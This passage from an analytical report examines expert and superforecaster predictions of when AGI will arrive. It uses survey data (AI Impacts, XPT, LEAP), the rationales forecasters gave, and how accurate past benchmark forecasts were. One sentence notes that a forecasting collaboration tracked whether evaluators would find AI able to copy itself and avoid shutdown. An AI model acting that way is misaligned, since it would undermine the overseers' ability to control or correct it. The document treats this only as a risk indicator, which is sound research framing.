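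Roboticists may see problems that people who train language models don't notice, so it is useful to compare their forecasts with those of other AI experts. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the median roboticist expected HLMI by 2065 and the median AI expert by 2061. A four-year gap is very small for a milestone that includes all physical work. If roboticists know about additional obstacles, either they don't expect those obstacles to cause much delay or they expect other parts of AI to take just as long.

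### Where researchers studied

The largest difference in the 2016 regression is hard to explain by knowledge of the open problems. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. The medians for China and the United States were 28 and 76 years. Many of those who had studied in Asia had since moved away, and everyone in the survey had published at one of the same two conferences in 2015.

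The two groups gave almost the same forecast for truck driving, 10.2 and 10.6 years. Their forecasts differed by about ten years for surgeons and by 64 years for full automation of labour. This is roughly what one would expect if background matters more when there is less evidence. But the forecasts also differed by ten years for shop staff, whose jobs both groups expected machines to be able to do within about 20 years, so distance into the future isn't the only cause.

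In the 2019 survey, when the analysis included only personal characteristics, researchers from Asian universities predicted a 49% shorter wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than those from North American universities. When the analysis also included features of the survey, only the question format remained significant. AI Impacts found a significant difference in HLMI dates between the same regions in 2022 and 2023. The surveys don't identify the cause of the regional gap, which could involve culture, career choice and different readings of an English-language question. But the gap is better evidence for the influence of background than for differences in technical knowledge.

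### Specialists and other forecasters

In XPT, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060. The AI specialists, who had more technical knowledge, gave an earlier median date of 2046. But the median for all the experts, including specialists in nuclear weapons and biology, was also 2046, so knowing about AI in particular made no visible difference. Only nine AI specialists answered, and one or two more could have moved their median by years.

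The tournament also gave participants four months to exchange arguments. If they had disagreed mainly because some of them knew things the others didn't, their dates should have moved closer together. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38%, but the AI specialists' rose by 35%. There were nine specialists, so one person's change of mind could explain the rise, but the result gives no sign that sharing knowledge brought them closer to agreement.

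In LEAP, which has a far larger panel, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Members of the public expected less progress than experts on most questions. For example, the public expected AI to score 50% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the experts expected 75%.

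Those results cover questions about AI's abilities, use and effects, not AGI dates. In LEAP's spring 2026 question about AGI, the superforecasters' median date was three years earlier than the experts'. The definitions differ from those in XPT, but since the order of the two groups can reverse, specialist knowledge doesn't seem to reliably make dates earlier or later.

The table puts these differences beside the effects of wording. "Wait" means the time until a 50% chance of the milestone.

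| Survey | What differed | Number of people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Question format | 1,714 in both groups together | 17 or 34 years |
| AI Impacts 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Tasks or occupations | 1,714 and 774 | 24 or 93 years |
| 2019 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | Question format | 289 | Wait 57% shorter with fixed probabilities |
| 2012–13 survey (Müller and Bostrom) | AGI-conference attendees or most-cited authors | 72 and 29 | 2040 or 2050 |
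| AI Impacts 2016 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*) | Citations | 352 in the whole survey | No significant effect |
| AI Impacts 2016 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*) | Seniority | 352 in the whole survey | No significant effect |
| AI Impacts 2016 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*) | Undergraduate study in Asia or North America | 352 in the whole survey | 30 or 74 years |
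| XPT 2022 (Hadshar) | AI specialists or superforecasters | 9 and 32–34 | 2046 or 2060 |
| LEAP 2025 (Murphy and colleagues) | Type of expert | 339 in the whole panel | Small differences, rarely significant; not AGI dates |

### What citations and job titles leave out

Citation counts and professional field are poor measures of how much a forecaster knows about unsolved problems, so surveys that rely on them can miss a real effect of that knowledge. A researcher can collect thousands of citations for a better image classifier without thinking about continual learning. A computer scientist on the LEAP panel may know less about the limits of current models than an economist who studies their use at work.

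Suppose that knowledge of the open problems has a correlation of 0.5 with AGI dates, which would make it a major influence. Suppose also that citations have a correlation of only 0.2 with that knowledge, and no other connection with the dates. The correlation between citations and dates is then

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$$

A survey of 352 people would miss a correlation that small about half the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the 2016 result is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't influence forecasts. The result is better evidence against using citations to decide whose forecast to trust.

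The people who know most may also be less likely to answer. In 2016, researchers who did not reply to the survey averaged about 4,500 citations and 11 years in the field, compared with 2,700 citations and 9 years for those who did. The survey team considered these differences small, but the differences leave fewer very experienced people in the comparison.

None of these surveys measures what respondents know about the open problems. Müller and Bostrom came closest when they asked about research approaches, but they asked for opinions, so a well-informed answer and a guess count the same. Survey organisers could test knowledge directly by describing a new training method to researchers and asking which tasks it will improve, before its developers publish the results. They could then compare each researcher's score with the AGI date that researcher gave, using one question format for everyone.

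## The technical reasons forecasters give

No survey has tested what forecasters know about the open problems, but LEAP asks its panelists to explain their forecasts. If knowing about those problems makes people give later dates, forecasters who expect slow progress should mention them often, and those who expect fast progress should say less about technical matters. In LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues collected 1.7 million words of explanations, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters.

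### Seven limitations

LEAP's organisers first asked panelists to name AI's cognitive limitations in their own words. They then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey, as they explained to a reader of *Introducing LEAP*. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the results of that survey, which ran in August and September 2025. In it, 277 experts forecast what share of the expert panel would agree, by the end of 2030, that each problem named was a serious limitation of the best AI systems.

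| Limitation | What AI would still do badly | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | Notice what it doesn't know, correct itself and teach itself new skills | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment | Act in the physical world, for example as a robot | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalisation | Handle tasks unlike those it trained on | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | Avoid presenting false statements as facts | 35% | 20–60% |
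| Shallow reasoning | Think through complicated or messy problems | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between systems | Work with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | Keep and use information over long periods | 20% | 10–40% |

The experts disagreed widely about most of these. For embodiment, the lowest tenth of forecasts were under 20% and the highest tenth were over 90%.

These are forecasts of votes, like LEAP's figure for "rapid" progress, so they are only indirect evidence of what each expert believes. "Serious" is also vague, since a limitation could be serious in 2030 and gone by 2032, or last for decades. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so a panelist could think embodiment will remain unsolved for fifty years without changing their AGI date.

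### Scaling or a new design

In their rationales, panelists disagreed mainly about whether scaling, which means using bigger models, more data and more computing power, would be enough to overcome AI's limitations. Those who expected few serious limitations in 2030 tended to think that scaling, together with better training after the main training run, would resolve most of the problems. Others thought the limitations were connected and that AI needed a new architecture, or basic design.

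This dispute matters more for some limitations than for others. Both sides mostly agreed that long-term memory is solvable. The more optimistic panelists pointed to databases in which a model can look up notes from earlier sessions. The others replied that models become less reliable as they have to keep track of more text, and that getting AI to work continuously for years, as a human expert does, is still a hard problem. Many saw collaboration as a matter of engineering and common standards, although the companies that own AI systems have competing interests and may not agree on those standards.

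Some of the disagreement about hallucination is over what counts as a serious limitation, so two panelists could forecast the same error rate and still disagree. One side expected AI to make fewer false statements as it got better at looking things up and checking its answers, while the other expected the remaining errors to matter in medicine and law.

The dispute over architecture is clearest for reasoning and generalisation. Some panelists accepted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and programming but thought that reasoning about messy everyday situations would require a breakthrough. Some thought current designs were inherently unable to generalise, while others expected synthetic data (AI-generated training material) to help.

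One panelist argued that machines can already navigate the real world, since a Waymo driverless car is basically a robot on wheels. A roboticist answered that robotics is "severely data restricted". Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but robots need data from robots at work, and it is hard to deploy enough of them to collect it. The argument for later forecasts depends on reasons like this one, which comes from the forecaster's own field and explains why the usual remedy of more data will be slow. But if most roboticists thought this way and expected a long delay, their HLMI dates in Walsh's survey should have been more than four years later than other experts'.

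Almost no panelists were optimistic about metacognition, which many called the core unsolved problem. One wrote that they didn't know how to solve it with reinforcement learning and that it needed "serious fundamental advances". That is a good reason to doubt that continuing with current methods will work, but it doesn't show how long the advances will take.

### The AAAI survey

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked whether "scaling up" current AI approaches, not just language models, could lead to AGI. According to Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76% of respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

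The survey had 475 respondents. The news site The Decoder reports that 67% came from academia and 53% from North America, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19% came from companies. The survey accompanied a report led by 24 AI researchers, which named long-term planning, continual learning and memory of particular past events among the gaps in current systems. LEAP's panelists gave a similar list a few months later.

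Landymore's headline calls scaling a "dead end", which is a stronger claim than the survey answers support. Scaling could be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. The question also didn't cover timing, and a person who thinks scaling will fail may expect someone to find the missing idea next year. Some researchers in the Cybernews poll gave an early date even though they believed AGI needs a breakthrough. AI Impacts' respondents answered in December 2024, while AAAI's study was under way, and gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within only 18 years. If the two groups hold similar views, most researchers doubt that present methods are enough but don't expect the missing ones to take very long.

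### Between an eight-hour task and AGI

In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which comes closer than any other question in the surveys to connecting obstacles with dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's article on that survey mentions the question but doesn't report the answers. It does give two dates that suggest how much the remaining obstacles matter.

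The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. But the median date for AGI was 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. For superforecasters the two dates were 2028 and 2047. Both groups therefore expect AGI to arrive about twenty years after AI that can do a day's programming by itself.

Weak metacognition and poor generalisation could account for those twenty years. So could LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, which limits running costs, and the rule that most of the panel must agree that AGI exists. A panelist who thought researchers would solve every technical problem by 2035 could still give a much later date if they expected running costs to stay high or other panelists to be slow to agree.

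### Slow forecasts without open problems

Many of the reasons LEAP forecasters give for expecting slow progress have little to do with abilities that AI lacks. On the question about the general speed of AI progress, Murphy and colleagues found that those who expected slow progress often cited the cost of computing power and the energy it requires. One expected energy to be the main bottleneck. But others said that faster progress would need a major change in AI technology, and some mentioned a shortage of good training data, which is partly a technical problem and partly a financial one.

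Another expert compared the economy to global shipping, where a blockage in the Suez Canal becomes much more costly if shipping grows dramatically. Similarly, AI might speed up most of a job and leave everyone waiting for the rest. There could be thousands of such bottlenecks that nobody will notice until the work around them gets faster. This is a sensible reason to expect slow change, but it is an argument about the economy, which an expert on neural networks has no special insight into.

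Panelists who gave low forecasts for drugs discovered by AI relied heavily on how long approval takes, which one panelist put at more than ten years. A few panelists expected older researchers to resist using AI in science. LEAP's questions here were about adoption, so such answers are natural, and they may be less common in forecasts of AGI itself. But even a technical objection can depend on a guess about people. One expert thought AI would need new methods to solve a famous mathematics problem, then wrote that the real delay would be waiting for researchers to take alternatives to language models seriously.

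The general public's late forecasts are harder to attribute to technical knowledge. Murphy and colleagues compared the public's forecasts with the experts' on 68 questions about AI's abilities, use and effects. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of them and more on 21%. In the spring 2026 survey, the public's median date for the eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'.

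Yet the public didn't expect more trouble from the seven limitations than the experts did. Its median forecast was between 25% and 35% for each, well below the experts' figures for metacognition, embodiment and generalisation. The answers are so similar that many people may not have distinguished between the limitations. Carelessness doesn't obviously explain the public's forecasts of slower progress, though. When Murphy and colleagues divided the public by accuracy on earlier, unrelated questions, the more accurate half did not consistently expect more or less progress than the less accurate half.

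The one exception to the pattern is the public's average answer for "rapid" progress by 2030, which was 26%, slightly above the experts' 23%, though people read that question in different ways. A defender of the argument could also say that the public expects slow progress because it is unfamiliar with AI, while experts who expect it have technical reasons. That may be true, but then readers can't tell from a late date alone which kind of forecaster gave it.

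### Which came first

Panelists submit a forecast and its rationale together, so a reader can't tell which came first. LEAP also awards prizes for the best rationales, as judged by people and language models. This rewards panelists for explaining a forecast well, even if they reached it some other way.

Some rationales seem to differ much more in outlook than in knowledge. One expert wrote that progress in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release didn't justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called the progress of the last three years immense and thought the next five could bring highly autonomous systems. They were judging almost the same period, and neither mentioned a fact that the other was likely to have missed. Still, most rationales are short, so either expert may have known much that they left out.

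Forecasters who expected fast progress also gave technical reasons. They cited METR's measurements of how quickly AI was learning to complete longer tasks, and the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. On FrontierMath, they argued that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were still new and had plenty of room to improve. Forecasters who expected slower progress replied that the quickest gains were over. Both sides used technical knowledge, so technical detail is not a reliable sign that a late forecast is well informed.

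A technical reason does not guarantee a good forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was 88%, while the actual result was 81%. Some forecasters had supported high forecasts by arguing that the problems suited reasoning models especially well. Forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, were too low, partly for the non-technical reason that many people thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores.

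### Working from reasons to dates

LEAP's published analysis sorts people by their forecasts, then describes what those with high and low forecasts tend to say, using words such as "many" and "several". It gives a good picture of the arguments but can't show how well a person's reasons predict their forecast.

An analysis could instead start with the reasons forecasters give. Readers who couldn't see the forecasts would record which open problems each rationale mentions, and statisticians would check how well those records predict the AGI dates. Finding almost no relationship would seriously weaken the argument for later forecasts, but even a strong relationship could arise because people choose a date and then look for problems to justify it.

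Asking for conditional forecasts would help with this. Let $s$ be the chance that researchers solve metacognition by 2030, $a$ the chance of AGI by 2040 if they do, and $b$ the chance if they don't. The overall chance of AGI by 2040 is

$$P = sa + (1-s)b$$

Suppose Ana gives metacognition a 40% chance of being solved, and puts AGI by 2040 at 70% if it is and 20% if it isn't. Her overall forecast is $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 40\%$. Ben agrees with those two conditional chances but gives metacognition an 80% chance of being solved, so his forecast is 60%. Chloe agrees with Ana's 40% for metacognition but puts AGI at 90% if it is solved and 40% if it isn't, which also gives 60%.

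All three might write a paragraph about metacognition, but their views on it explain only why Ben's forecast is higher than Ana's. Chloe gives metacognition the same chance of being solved as Ana does, so her higher forecast must have another source, perhaps other technical knowledge or optimism, or both. Ana's conditional forecasts also commit her to raising her forecast to 70% if researchers solve metacognition by 2030 and she has learned nothing else important. If it stays at 40%, doubt about metacognition probably wasn't what kept it low.

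An experiment would be stronger evidence. The organisers could show a new research result on metacognition to a random half of the panel and see whether that half's AGI dates moved more than the other half's.

Murphy and colleagues planned to study what drives expert disagreement, including whether panelists fall into distinct schools of thought. They had already found that profession explains very little. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert showed a significant difference, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. Sarma and colleagues suggest that questioning the same people repeatedly could help separate real changes of mind from noise. LEAP began doing this in spring 2026, when it repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 out of 10 in about nine months. In its article, the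 institute doesn't say whether the people who changed their answers were those whose named obstacles had shrunk.

No published study appears to have asked AGI forecasters to say in advance how solving each problem would change their dates, and then checked whether those dates moved. The closest existing work, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, is about the risk from AI rather than when AGI will arrive. In it, people who disagreed about that risk looked for questions whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their views, while the worried group said they would worry less if no such finding appeared.

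## How accurate expert forecasts of AI progress have been

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but many of the same forecasters have also predicted test scores, competition results and company revenues, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed.

### Mathematics and hydrogen in the XPT

The XPT's participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

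| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to professional level) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

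The first three rows reflect less badly on the forecasters than they seem to. They appear to show the probability forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only 50% on that measure, since half of all results should land above the median forecast. By that standard, the experts' probabilities were somewhat low and the superforecasters' were very low. Scores on the three tests also rose because of the same few language models, so the results are closer to one surprise than three. The Olympiad was a yes-or-no question, and both groups did badly on it, with Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters.

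The experts' forecasts were closer on all four results because they expected faster progress. If knowing the open problems leads people to expect slower progress, the experts should have forecast slower progress than the other group.

But experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts leaned toward fast progress in both fields, and this looked like insight in AI because AI did move quickly. The same pattern would appear if optimists were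 more likely to enter a field, although two fields are too few to prove that this is the cause.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

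Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, experts could improve on a trend line mainly by predicting when the trend will change, and these results give little sign that they can.

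The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked about HLMI and 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Each participant received a random subset of the questions, so only some of the 352 respondents forecast any one task. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimated when each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

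Levermore (2023) scored these forecasts six and a half years later. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had predicted that every task would take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or two-thirds as long (0.29), so they judged the overall pace well.

They were much less good at saying which tasks would come first. Someone who had no idea, and simply gave every task a 31% chance, would have scored

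$$0.31 \times (1 - 0.31)^2 + 0.69 \times 0.31^2 \approx 0.21$$

which is the same score. Levermore tried a different comparison. He shuffled the experts' forecasts among the tasks at random and got 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they knew which areas would advance fastest. But shuffled forecasts are easy to beat, because they are confident about the wrong tasks, and a flat 31% isn't confident about anything. In fairness to the experts, his method rounds their forecasts to 10%, 50% or 90%, and he thinks such shortcuts made their score 5–10% worse than it should be. That would still leave them only slightly ahead of the flat guess.

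The experts tended to underestimate progress on language and code and overestimate progress on video games. Under this rounding, AI did six tasks that they had given only a 10% chance, and five of the six involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs. The four tasks that AI failed to do despite a 50% chance were folding laundry, playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, and playing Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. A researcher in 2016 who listed language as an open problem and games as nearly solved would have had roughly the reverse of the order in which AI progressed.

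Judging whether AI had done a task was sometimes difficult. Levermore thought the number of tasks done could be anywhere from 7 to 15, and he later changed his verdict on two, beating the best StarCraft players and explaining the moves in a computer game. The longest argument was about whether AI could write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. In the comments on the LessWrong forum version of his article, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, one reader cited a philosophy professor who had called a student's essay the best in the class before learning that the student had used ChatGPT. Levermore didn't accept this, since the student might have written much of it. Another reader had ChatGPT write about whaling and the industrial revolution and showed the result to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9, or maybe 6. He thought GPT-4, which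 came out that March, probably did meet the standard. Counting the essay as done would have made the experts' score about 0.02 worse.

A few months later, Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and did count the essay, giving 11 successes. Even his own tables differ, since one counts speech transcription and reconstructing a scene from video as done and the other doesn't.

### The same questions six years later

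AI Impacts asked researchers about the same tasks again in summer 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. The table lists the year by which each panel gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, along with Alexander's verdicts as of June 2023.

| Task | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
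| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not yet |

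By his count, nine tasks on the list had been done, all earlier than the 2022 panel had predicted. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being done that early. Some had already been done when the panel made its forecasts. A program called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but in 2022 the panel expected that milestone in 2027.

Respondents may have assumed that a survey would include only tasks AI couldn't already do, and so taken the question to mean something harder. That can't explain the other errors, because ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey ended and, according to the judges, accomplished five of the tasks that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

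Alexander suggests that many respondents chose a wait that sounded right for a problem of that difficulty, such as a few years for something moderately hard, and would have given much the same wait in any year. The median task's forecast date moved by three years between the surveys, compared with six if the waits had been fixed and none if the dates had been firm. If he is right, the 2016 panel did well partly by luck, because its usual wait for a moderately hard problem happened to end just as language models became good.

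Forecasting a constant wait can be reasonable, as with the 20-sided die, but not for a poker milestone that a program has already passed. The 2022 forecasts also barely predicted the order in which AI would do the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the panel expected each task and how soon AI did it. This is some of the best evidence that machine-learning researchers, as a group, can't predict which problems will take AI longest to solve, though few of them work on poker or essays.

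The panel did revise its forecasts for the hardest tasks, moving its date for AI theorem-proving 29 years earlier, to 2037. Even that date looks late given the research mathematics that AI models produced in 2026.

The scores so far cover only the fixed-probabilities format. Respondents in the fixed-years format were usually less optimistic here too. For example, they gave a top-forty hit within ten years a 27.5% chance, compared with 50% in the other format. Those ten-year forecasts came due in 2026, so we can now check which format produces more accurate forecasts.

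### A contest that tested the reasons

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on Hypermind, a commercial forecasting site, to predict the best scores AI would reach on four tests by June 2022. They predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, both above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasts were slightly too low for a test of recognising what happens in videos, and slightly too high for a test of recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system.

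Small prizes don't seem to explain the error in the MATH forecast. The average payout was only about $80 per test, but he also paid roughly $2,500 to a group with a strong track record, and the 2022 result was near the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026. The timing did make the error look worse. Google's Minerva, which set the 2022 record, appeared on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

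In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) scored a second round of forecasts, including his own. Accuracy reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both well within his predicted ranges. He ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with himself or slightly ahead, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and then Hypermind. The XPT had no questions about 2023, so he judged its participants by comparing their 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus.

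The experts may have beaten the superforecasters simply by keeping up with the news. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, apparently because they hadn't noticed that Minerva had already reached 50%. Knowing how good AI already was helped the experts, and an expert can know that without any special understanding of what AI still lacks.

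Steinhardt had also written down where he expected the gains on MATH to come from. This is rare, and it makes it possible to check the reasons as well as the number. He thought the likeliest sources were a better way of choosing among a model's many attempts at a problem, extra training on mathematical text, and better use of step-by-step reasoning. Together, he could easily imagine them adding 14 points. By his own later estimate, the score rose by about 18 points:

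- About 11 came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva. He had thought a better-trained version of the older model probably wouldn't appear, and that a larger one might not.
- About 8 came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, which was close to one of his ideas but not quite what he had in mind.
- The model had less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, which probably cost it a point.

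A better way of choosing among attempts added about 10 points in the same research, but it relied on data that the contest didn't allow. He called his reasoning "good but not great", which seems fair. His total was nearly right though its parts were often wrong, so an expert's accurate forecast doesn't show that the expert's explanation was correct. On MMLU, he expected general improvements in language models to account for most of the progress, and they did.

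### LEAP's first results

LEAP's experts forecast that AI models would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's article pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five. The best models had each solved one when LEAP asked the question, so the experts were in effect predicting that models would solve two problems in 2026 and five by the end of 2030.

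The reader also noted that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so solving five was a smaller improvement than it seemed. The test is so small that solving one problem by luck adds almost seven percentage points. But the question resolves on the best score, so the 2026 result will be at least 33%. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, so not everyone was surprised.

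The experts' median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, using a set of problems corrected by Epoch AI. A model that scores that high on the hardest problems has almost certainly passed 75% on the easier ones too, about four years ahead of the forecast.

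The forecast for METR's time horizon was more accurate. This horizon is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was about an hour and a half. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

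In the first half of May, the time horizon passed the public's forecast for December and came within 18 minutes of the experts' forecast. One more doubling before the end of the year would take it past 6 hours, nearly twice what the experts expected. The experts forecast that it would reach eight hours in 2030, but eight hours was less than one and a half doublings from the May result.

### Tests and their effects

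It would be wrong to conclude that people always underestimate test scores. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, most of them with a few years' experience in AI. They were an unusual group, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Question | Starting point | Forecast | Outcome |
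|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: programming | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
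| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's forecasts of test results were roughly right overall, with some too high and others too low. The forecasters were helped by OpenAI's announcement of a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was running. The median forecast for FrontierMath was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards.

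The Epoch analyst thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, and models seemed close to solving those. This technical reasoning was misleading because the difficulty levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems a model could solve.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores on the five tests than people who expected it later. People with later dates made very slightly more accurate forecasts, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). A year of test scores therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's dates.

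The forecasters' largest error was on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. With the correct figure, $6.4 billion, and the two- to threefold annual growth that many of them assumed, they could have forecast about $19 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold. The forecasters were also overconfident. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the true figure, compared with 70–87% for the tests.

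These results suggest that forecasters who are enthusiastic about AI don't always exaggerate its practical effects. The forecasters did overestimate public concern, which some expected to jump as AI took people's jobs. But they underestimated revenue, and they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high". OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that models could give much useful help to people without expert training.

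A METR trial in early 2025 is better evidence of overestimation, because it measured work directly. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterward they still believed it had saved them time.

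METR's result applies to a few programmers using early-2025 tools on code they already understood, where AI helps least. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, the results suggested a speed-up, but METR considered its size unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The experts' error still matters because the machine-learning specialists among them knew the tools well, yet predicted a speed-up when the tools slowed the programmers down.

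The AI Futures Project also overestimated the pace of progress at first. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The project later estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, an event the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would instead happen after about 46 months, in early 2029. Based on the November 2026 METR report, the group then concluded that progress had sped up again.

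### From a missed score to an AGI date

How much to correct experts' AGI dates for their past errors depends on which forecasts one uses. LEAP's experts expected a programming score to take five years, and it arrived almost at once. Shortening a 25-year wait for AGI by the same proportion would leave almost no wait. The 2016 task forecasts imply no correction, because shortening every wait would have made them less accurate.

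Test scores are also the part of AI progress most likely to outpace forecasts. People write tests with clear answers that a computer can mark, and developers then work hard to raise their scores. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier test of language prediction, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. A forecaster who knew of several cases like this might have been less surprised by progress on MATH, even without knowing anything about the open problems in mathematical reasoning.

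People who revise their AGI dates after a surprise often seem unsure how far to move them. On Metaculus, the forecast for a fairly easy version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason that Alexander could identify, and dropped sharply again in April 2022, apparently because of PaLM, a Google language model much like GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. Some forecasters said PaLM had confirmed that larger models would keep improving. One of the site's top hundred forecasters replied that the crowd should have known this already. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then barely moved the date.

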